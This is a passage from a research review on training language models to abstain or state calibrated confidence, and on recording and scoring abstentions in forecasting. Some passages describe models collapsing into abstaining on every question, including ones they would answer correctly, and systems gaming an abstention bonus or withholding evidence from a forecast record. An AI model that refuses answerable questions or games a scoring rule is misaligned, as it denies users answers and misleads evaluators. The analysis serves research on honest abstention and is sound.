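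On open-ended maths problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03 percent of the time before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first on examples in which they had replaced a random 30 percent of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this version abstained on 39 percent of the problems. But only 57 percent of its remaining answers were right, compared with 66 percent for the version that never abstained, so it had apparently not learned which problems to abstain on.

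Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had more success with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They gave abstentions a reward of 0 and trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B with error penalties ranging from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, about 15 percent of all answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, less than 2 percent were wrong, and the model abstained on about 10 percent of the simpler puzzles and 60 percent of the more complex ones.

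The copy trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. Answering is worthwhile under that penalty only above 95 percent confidence, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99 percent of the puzzles it answered. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored that copy with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, whereas always abstaining earns 0. Training with a penalty of 20 therefore failed to produce a model that answered some of the puzzles, even though doing so could have earned a higher reward.

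### Why training can collapse

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, if the reward for abstaining is 0.8, answering an easy question earns 0.1 more than abstaining and answering a hard one earns 0.6 less. If training adjusted the model's behaviour on each question separately, the model would keep answering the easy ones. But training that makes it less likely to answer hard questions can also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Because the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, the model may stop answering both.

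Once a model rarely answers, it has trouble starting again. Let m be the average gain from answering a question instead of abstaining, and let the probability of answering be

a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where training adjusts the number v. The average reward then changes with v at the rate

a(1 − a)m.

When a is 50 percent, this is 0.25m. When a is 0.1 percent, it is about 0.001m, so even a question that the model would certainly get right has almost no effect on the model. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, a(1 − a), and so shrinks with it. The average reward rises as the model stops giving answers that were losing points, so a chart of the reward seems to show the model improving.

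The researchers confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100 percent to less than 1 percent within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100 percent. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

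The training method can also change the penalty the designer chose. GRPO, a popular method, compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If only one attempt gives an answer, this division cancels the size of the penalty. A wrong answer then discourages answering exactly as much as a right answer encourages it, whether the stated penalty is 1 or 9. This pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, even if the designer wanted a threshold of 90 percent.

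A designer may be able to predict a collapse before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the break-even penalty for an error, at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average. It is p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy when it answers. For a small Qwen model that got 70 percent of grade-school maths problems right, this is about 2.3. Two runs with a penalty of about 9 collapsed, but the model kept answering in a run with a penalty of about 3. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that a run with a penalty slightly above break-even can avoid collapse if the model's accuracy improves before it stops answering.

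This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it as the model improves. They tested such a schedule on a logic task where the model could either attempt an answer that a program would check or make an unchecked claim that always earned a small reward. When the checkable answer was the correct choice, the model trained with the schedule kept choosing it at least 67 percent of the time. When training used the final rewards from the start, this share fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering.

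### Changing what training maximizes

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the reward for choosing a safe option had a very narrow useful range in a maze task. A small neural network earned 1 for reaching the goal, c for going to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With c at 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving. At all tested values from 0.3 up, it always went to the safe square.

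They therefore replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) ln S + c ln(1 − E),

where S is the probability of success and E the probability of an error. As S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to solve the task does not fade away.

Suppose a model has a fixed chance q of getting a question right when it tries. The formula's value is then highest if the model always tries when q is at least c, and otherwise tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). If c is 0.8 and q is 0.2, this probability is 0.25. The threshold for always trying is the same as under the three-valued reward, but the model still attempts some hard questions, and those attempts can show whether it has become better at them.

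On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gave wrong answers 79.1 percent of the time at its boldest setting and 8.9 percent at its most cautious. Its share of right answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting. In Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid the mines without clearing the board, the new objective increased wins. With c at 0.5, the model won 77.4 percent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 percent, compared with 67.4 and 17.0 percent when training rewarded only wins. A model trained with an ordinary three-valued reward never won and never hit a mine.

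### Following the model's own success rate

Another approach adjusts the incentive to abstain question by question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and has the model attempt every training question eight times. It then adds 1 − 2s to the learning signal for abstaining, where s is the share of answered attempts that were right. This raises the signal by 0.6 when one answer in five was right, and lowers it by 0.6 when four in five were.

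Pan and colleagues object that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining sets the same 50 percent threshold for every question, but their adjustment does not move this threshold. The adjustment changes sign at exactly 50 percent, so it only strengthens the incentive to answer easy questions and abstain on hard ones.

The adjustment is added after the training method compares the attempts with one another. When the reward itself was changed instead, abstentions on hard questions raised the group's average, so the few right answers stood out less. Accuracy fell to 66.3 percent, from 67.1 percent with the fixed reward.

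The benefit of the final method is uncertain. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that includes unanswerable questions, it abstained more appropriately than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, it would win at least 17 about 36 percent of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 made both abstention and accuracy much worse, so the method may also be sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

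*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) bases the reward for abstaining on the agreement among a model's answers instead of their accuracy. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten have the same meaning, and for marking it "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for right answers discourages the model from giving the same wrong answer repeatedly.

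Their comparison also shows that training a model to copy examples of abstention can make it abstain too often. Llama3-8B originally answered 68 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly. Three methods of this kind lowered that to between 20 and 26 percent, while the reward for agreement lowered it only to 62 percent. None of the methods trained on questions from that test.

### Stating a confidence and leaving the threshold to the user

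A model trained to abstain has to apply someone's threshold for answering. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a project led by ByteDance, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model to serve users with different thresholds. Their goal, which they call behavioural calibration, is for the model to abstain exactly when its chance of being right is below the user's threshold.

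They first put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. This failed because Qwen3-4B abstained about as often at every threshold, and too often even when errors carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar problem on maths questions. When they trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt, raising it from 0 to 10 increased abstention by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. Verbal instructions may work better. Arora and colleagues produced their AIME results with a single model that learned five levels of caution from phrases such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

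Wu and colleagues then had the model answer every question and state its confidence c that the answer was right. Averaging the three-valued reward over all thresholds, like averaging a test score over all credits, brings in the Brier loss:

reward = X − (c − X)²,

where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same combination of a correctness reward and a proper score under the name RLCR, "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calls a strictly proper score the standard way to train a model's confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

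The Brier loss alone would be a poor reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0 percent. With both terms, a model that has a chance q of being right and reports q earns q² on average. Improving q from 50 to 51 percent adds about 0.01, but improving it from 0 to 1 percent adds only 0.0001, so the reward gives little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

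The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The last column is the Brier loss a model would have had if it had stated its average accuracy for every answer.

| Model | Right answers | Brier loss of stated confidence | Brier loss of stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward for correctness only | 36.1 percent | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for correctness and calibration | 39.5 percent | 0.161 | 0.239 |
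| GPT-5 | 68.0 percent | 0.208 | 0.218 |

The calibration reward did not reduce accuracy, and the small model's stated confidence became more informative than GPT-5's. Much less of this improvement carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the Brier loss fell from 0.762 before training to 0.341 after, but the model got only 5.8 percent of the questions right, so stating 5.8 percent every time would have given a loss of 0.055. The model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones but remained far too confident, which only partly supports Wu and colleagues' description of calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects.

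The evidence on whether to train for confidence or for abstention is mixed. Che and colleagues favour training for confidence. On the mixture of questions that had caused constant abstention, rewarding correctness and calibration raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43 to 69 percent and reduced its Brier loss from 0.27 to 0.22. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test whether the model could state the same numbers in words.

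Two other comparisons favour training for abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their separately trained models scored higher than an RLCR-style model with a threshold whenever errors carried a penalty. Arora and colleagues found that their new objective gave more correct answers at the same error rate. Training for abstention can therefore produce better decisions if it doesn't collapse. It is also easier to apply to a task such as Minesweeper, where the model has to choose a safe course over many moves and has no single answer to attach a confidence to.

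A stated confidence gives the user more information than an abstention, which shows only that the model's confidence was probably below the threshold for answering. If the model states 60 percent, one user can accept the answer and another can reject it, and an aggregator can combine the estimate with others.

### When to hand over to a fallback

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that can abandon a question partway through its reasoning. A fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model, may then take over, and the reward for abstaining, r, represents the value of that fallback. A short calculation gives the rule for when to stop.

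1. At some point in the reasoning, let C be the average reward the model can expect if it continues.
2. If it stops with probability a, its expected reward is ar + (1 − a)C.
3. This is a straight line in a, so the best choice is to stop for certain if C is below r and to continue for certain if C is above r.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, C is the chance that the final answer will be right, provided the model doesn't stop later. The option to stop later would increase C, which makes the rule circular. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by calculating C as if the model always continued to the end. They prove that the resulting rule earns at least as much on average as either never stopping or handing over every question at the start.

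The rule can still make a model stop too early. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being right, the fallback is worth 0.6, and the model's next step is a check that will reveal whether its solution works. Under the rule, the model stops at once and earns 0.6. If it ran the check, half the time it would earn 1, and otherwise it would hand over for 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can be valuable when an unpromising line of reasoning might recover.

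To apply the rule, they trained a small additional network to estimate the chance of success from a language model's internal activity after each word or part of a word. Phi-3-mini got 16 percent of a set of olympiad problems right. When the rule made it abandon 90 percent of them, 64 percent of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34 percent for the best method that decided at a fixed point. For a stronger Qwen model, the figures were 91 and 75 percent. Abandoning so many problems reduced the share of the full set that Phi-3-mini answered correctly from 16 percent to 6.4 percent.

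If r represents the value of the fallback, it should vary with the fallback's quality. Suppose a test has equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems. The model gets 70 percent of each type right, while the expert who takes over when it abstains gets 95 percent of the algebra and 40 percent of the geometry right. With a fixed r, the model either answers everything (r below 0.7) and 70 percent of the answers are right, or leaves everything to the expert (r above 0.7) and 67.5 percent are right. If r instead equals the expert's chance of success on each type of problem, the expert does the algebra, the model does the geometry, and 82.5 percent of the answers are right. Davidov and colleagues use a fixed r and leave a varying one to future work.

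When a forecasting system abstains, a default probability replaces its forecast. Training the system for this would mean scoring each abstention by the default's Brier loss on that question, which none of these studies does. Their rewards for abstaining are either fixed during training or, as in Pan and colleagues' work, depend on the model's own success rate rather than the default's. Learning to defer comes closest, because it scores each deferral by the other party's loss, but its standard versions deal with classification.

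The difference could matter a great deal for forecasts. In the running example, with the market price as the default, the informed system does best by answering, with an expected loss of 0.1875. The uninformed system, which has not seen the price, does best by abstaining, although its expected loss from answering would be only 0.09. If every abstention instead counted as a fixed loss of 0.10, the informed system would do better by abstaining and the uninformed one by answering, so training could teach both the wrong choice.

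## What the report should contain

The uninformed system in the running example knows only that such events have happened in 10 percent of past cases. It can submit 10 percent without comment, which is an unlabelled number. It can leave the field for its own probability blank. Or it can leave that field blank and enter "10 percent, base rate" in a separate one, which is a labelled default.

| | Unlabelled number | Blank | Labelled default |
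|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader tell the system's own view from a borrowed one? | No | Yes, but the reader has to find a substitute | Yes |
| Can a scorer or aggregator use it? | Yes, but an aggregator may count a borrowed number as new evidence | Only after choosing a default | Yes |
| Does it reward honest abstention? | No, because abstaining looks the same as answering | It depends on what the scorer fills in | Abstaining costs nothing, and a small bonus can reward it |

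Leaving the probability blank can penalize a system for being honest. If the scorer counts a blank as 50 percent, a system with nothing to add does better by answering 10 percent, which hides its lack of information. If the system can instead abstain by reporting 10 percent labelled as a default, it gets the same score as it would by answering 10 percent, and a bonus of 0.0001 for abstaining would break the tie. A bonus that small would attract only systems whose belief is within one percentage point of the default.

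The scorer should use its own published default, even if the system suggests another. Otherwise, a system whose own estimate was 25 percent could enter that number as its "default" and receive the bonus for abstaining on top of the score for a good forecast.

Labels also help an aggregator. If two systems both enter 22 percent and name the same market as the source, the aggregator can count the price once.

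### A record for a missing probability

A reader needs more than a two-word label to judge the default. The table shows a fuller record for the uninformed system, and for the informed system when its operator withholds the 25 percent. The base rate comes from an imaginary count of past cases.

| Field | Uninformed system | Informed system, forecast withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability | Absent | Absent |
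| Reason for abstaining | Nothing to add to the base rate; did not search for news or prices | Operator's decision |
| Default | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Source and date of the default | 12 events in 120 past cases, up to the end of 2025 | 12 events in 120 past cases, up to the end of 2025 |
| Evidence that the default leaves out | None | Yes |

The uninformed system could honestly write 10 percent in the top row, since that is the probability it assigns. But if it leaves the row empty, the reader can see that the 10 percent comes from counting past cases and that the system has not assessed this one.

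The reason should state whether the system looked for evidence, because a search that found nothing gives the reader some assurance that there is no major news. The date matters most when the default is a market price, which can change within hours.

Only the reason and the last row distinguish the two systems. A reader who sees that the informed system has further evidence knows that 10 percent is not its view, and can look for a market price or ask someone else. An operator who wants the reader to stay at 10 percent has a motive to enter "none" falsely, so evaluators need a way to check that entry.

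### Experiments with labels and blanks

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested something close to these formats. They showed 198 people photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI model had left all 80 photographs to humans because it was likely to be wrong about them. With each photograph, people saw the model's guess, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The table shows how often they were right. The figures in the last column are calculated from averages reported in the paper.

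| | Without the model's guess | With the model's guess |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 58.4 percent | about 56.5 percent |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9 percent | about 59 percent |

The message helped whether or not people saw the guess, possibly because it warned them that the photograph was difficult. An unlabelled guess hurt accuracy most when it was wrong. People were then right 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent in the other conditions.

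A default can still help readers if it contains information, as a sound base rate or market price does. The model's guesses in Bondi and colleagues' study were worthless on average because the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on exactly half of them.

A blank can also mislead people who know what it means. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. An AI model gave a score for each cause. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the scores most likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you". About nine in ten of the replaced scores were wrong. The table covers only the decisions those scores concerned.

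| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 percent | 31 percent | 40 percent |
| AI's scores shown | 50 percent | 41 percent | 55 percent |
| "The model defers to you" | 55 percent | 42 percent | 41 percent |

Hiding the bad scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although each had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the scores for the remaining conditions may have drawn their attention away. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. A labelled default, such as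 how common each condition is among these patients, might have reminded clinicians that the condition was still possible, but the study didn't show them one.

Readers may also overlook a blank. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) cites research showing that people notice what is present more readily than what is missing, unless something directs them to the gap.

Studies of charts provide more evidence on marking gaps. In a study with 30 people, *Visualizing Missing Data* (Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd, 2005) compared charts that showed missing values as zeros, left them out, or marked them with a special symbol. It concluded that charts need to indicate missing information. According to *Where's My Data?* (Song and Szafir, 2018), people preferred explicit marking, but the designs made no significant difference to their performance, and they answered confidently even when crucial data were missing.

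In one of the larger experiments Song and Szafir then ran themselves, 66 people judged whether the first or second half of a line graph had the higher average. When the graph left gaps where data were missing, people rated the quality of the data at 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 7. When it filled the gaps and marked the added values in colour or with error bars joined to the line, the ratings were mostly between 4.3 and 4.5. The style of marking had no significant effect on accuracy, but the choice of values did. Their answers agreed with the remaining data 81 percent of the time when the added values continued the line between neighbouring points, 77 percent when they were the overall average, and 73 percent when they were zeros.

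A label therefore can't make up for a poor default, and it may even make the default seem more credible. For example, zeros with joined error bars got higher quality ratings than zeros marked in other ways. But *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021) found that people reasoned more about data quality, and made decisions more consistently, when a chart showed estimates for missing values instead of hiding them. *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of this research, cautions that most such studies are controlled experiments with numerical data, so their findings may not apply to more realistic settings.

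An unlabelled default could also act as an anchor, a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it. *50 Years of Anchoring* combines 2,603 measurements of this effect. People who had seen a high number gave estimates 0.82 standard deviations above those of people who had seen a low one. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical estimate in the high group was higher than about 79 percent of those in the low group. The published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports weaker or no effects when the number is random, when people have an incentive to be accurate, or when researchers try to counter the bias.

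A label might be one such step, but none of these experiments compares a labelled base rate with the same number presented as a forecast. Readers can also reasonably move their estimates some way towards a base rate, since it is evidence. The label should help them decide how far to move, but how much it helps is still unknown.

### "Probably higher than the base rate"

A system might decline to give a number but add that the probability is "probably higher than the base rate". Critics can reasonably object that this is already part of a forecast. Suppose a reader knows that a bonus of 0.01 makes a system abstain whenever its belief is between 0 and 20 percent, and considers every value in that range equally likely. If the system only abstains, the reader's best estimate is 10 percent. If it adds "higher", the estimate rises to 15 percent. With a well-calibrated system, knowing the exact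 belief would reduce the reader's expected Brier loss by 0.0033 on average, and knowing only the direction reduces it by 0.0025. The system therefore provides three quarters of the benefit of its forecast and still collects the bonus for abstaining.

The system also takes no risk if nobody scores the hint. A scorer can fix this by treating "higher" as buying, at the default price, a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens. With a default of 10 percent, the system gains 90 cents if the event happens and loses 10 cents if it does not. If the system believes the probability is p, its expected gain is p − 0.10 dollars, which is positive exactly when p is above 10 percent. "Lower" counts as selling the same contract.

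The stakes have to be small, however. If the scorer added the full amount to the Brier score, a system would always gain more by giving a direction than the (p − 0.10)² it gains by stating its probability, so no system would state one. Stakes a hundredth of that size would widen the abstention band by only about half a percentage point on each side.

The case for accepting a direction, such as "more likely", is that a system sometimes has nothing more precise to report. It might read that talks between a port and its workers have broken down but have no record of how often this leads to a strike. If it can only report a number or nothing, it has to invent a figure or leave out that a strike now looks more likely.

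A range can be more helpful than a direction. In the earlier example, the reader who knows only the base rate should pay 15,000 dollars for prevention if the probability is above 15 percent. "Higher than 10 percent" leaves that decision open, but "20 to 35 percent" settles it. Since no score can be strictly proper for ranges, the scorer may still have to enter the default and keep the range in the record for readers. The record should count directions and ranges as partial answers, separately from full answers and abstentions.

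### Partial answers in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has long given partial answers. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) matches what lead authors report to what they can establish.

| What the authors can establish | What they should report |
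|---|---|
| Not even the direction of a change | The quality of the evidence, how far it agrees, and what could push the result either way |
| The direction only | Their confidence in it, if possible, and why they do not expect the opposite |
| An order of magnitude | Their confidence in it, if possible, and their assumptions |
| A range | Its probability, if possible, and what determines its ends |
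| A probability | The probability and their assumptions |
| A full distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, including extreme outcomes |

The guidance also distinguishes a probability near 50 percent from a lack of knowledge. In IPCC reports, "about as likely as not" means a probability of 33 to 66 percent, and authors must not use the phrase to mean that they don't know. If they cannot give a probability or a level of confidence, they describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. In guidance for its previous assessment, the IPCC had already asked authors to explain the evidence for each direction when a trend could go either way.

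Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors must provide a "traceable account" of the evidence behind whatever they report, much like the source and reason in the record above. They also warn that groups can stay too close to earlier estimates, and suggest that members write down their own views before any discussion. A reader could similarly form an estimate before looking at the default.

The IPCC asks its authors to give a probability only when their confidence in it is high. That rule would be a poor fit for forecasting, because a proper score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe even when the evidence is thin. A forecast record can include both the probability and a note that little evidence supports it.

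The IPCC's experience is also a reason to keep records simple. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, mentions criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its three scales remain unclear.

### Inconclusive results in medical studies

Studies of medical tests have a similar problem when a test gives no clear result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting inconclusive results separately from positive and negative ones, which expands the usual four-cell table to six cells. Here is an invented example with 200 patients.

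| | Positive | Inconclusive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the disease | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 patients without it | 9 | 10 | 81 |

If researchers drop the inconclusive results, the test appears to detect 87.5 percent of cases (70 of 80) and to clear 90 percent of healthy patients (81 of 90). A cautious method called "intention to diagnose" counts every inconclusive result as an error, which lowers these figures to 70 and 81 percent. A reader who has all six cells can calculate both versions.

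The extra column can also show that an inconclusive result is informative. In this example, an inconclusive result is twice as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. For someone who had a 10 percent chance of disease before the test, that result raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 percent.

Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) explain in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* why the reason for a missing result matters. A result is "missing" if nobody recorded one, and "uninterpretable" if the test took place but produced something unusable, such as a blurred image. An "indeterminate" result is valid but equally likely with or without the disease, so it leaves the probability of disease unchanged. When a forecasting system studies a question and finds nothing to add to the default, the outcome is much like an indeterminate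 result. A crash is more like a blurred image, and the remedy is to run the system again.

Researchers often ignore this advice. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a review in which only a third of studies adequately reported inconclusive results and how they handled them, although the STARD reporting guideline for such studies calls for both. They also cite evidence that simple rules for handling these results, including "intention to diagnose", can substantially distort estimates of a test's accuracy. The separate column does not commit the reader to any one rule.

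Some studies also publish the test's yield, the share of patients for whom it gave a usable result. *Fibroadenoma of the breast in a South African population*, a pilot study of 91 women, reports yield alongside the usual measures of accuracy. Yield corresponds to a forecasting system's coverage and is 85 percent in the invented example.

### Four figures for an evaluation

An evaluation of a system that sometimes abstains should report the system's coverage, its average loss on the questions it answered, its average loss on all questions with defaults filled in, and its gain over the default. The gain is the default's average loss on all questions minus the system's. Because the two losses are equal on every question where the system abstains, the gain also equals the coverage multiplied by the system's average advantage over the default on the questions it answered.

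Suppose four systems take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The default's average loss is 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.25 on the hard ones, so its overall loss is 0.15.

| System | Coverage | Loss on answered questions | Loss with defaults filled in | Gain over the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: answers everything and slightly improves on the default | 100 percent | 0.13 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
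| Copier: repeats the default on easy questions and abstains on hard ones | 50 percent | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Specialist: answers only hard questions and does well on them | 50 percent | 0.19 | 0.12 | +0.03 |
| Guesser: answers everything by adding random errors to the default | 100 percent | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Ranked by coverage alone, the guesser ties with the generalist. The copier has the lowest loss on answered questions and the specialist has the highest, although the specialist improved on the default more than any other system.

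The loss with defaults filled in ranks these four systems correctly, but it gives them credit for the default's accuracy. If the scorer switched the default to a market price with an average loss of 0.10, a system that never answered would score 0.10, which looks better than the generalist's 0.13.

The gain removes that credit but depends on how good the default is. Against a default of 50 percent, which has a loss of 0.25 on every question, the generalist's gain would be 0.12 and even the guesser's would be 0.09. The report therefore has to state the default next to the gain. The gain also doesn't show where an improvement comes from. A gain of 0.02 could mean an advantage of 0.02 on every question or of 0.20 on a tenth of them, and someone deciding when to consult the system needs to know which. With only 100 questions, luck could easily account for differences as small as those in the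 table, so each figure needs a margin of error.

Evaluators can also check a system's reasons for abstaining by making it answer the questions it declined. Bondi and colleagues could do this because they had their model's classification of every photograph. The model was right on 97.8 percent of the photographs it kept and on 57.7 percent of the roughly 1 percent it left to humans, so it was deferring on photographs it was more likely to get wrong. For a forecasting system, evaluators can compare the forecasts it makes under this test with the default. If its forecasts are consistently better, the system was wrong to report "none" for evidence that the default leaves out.
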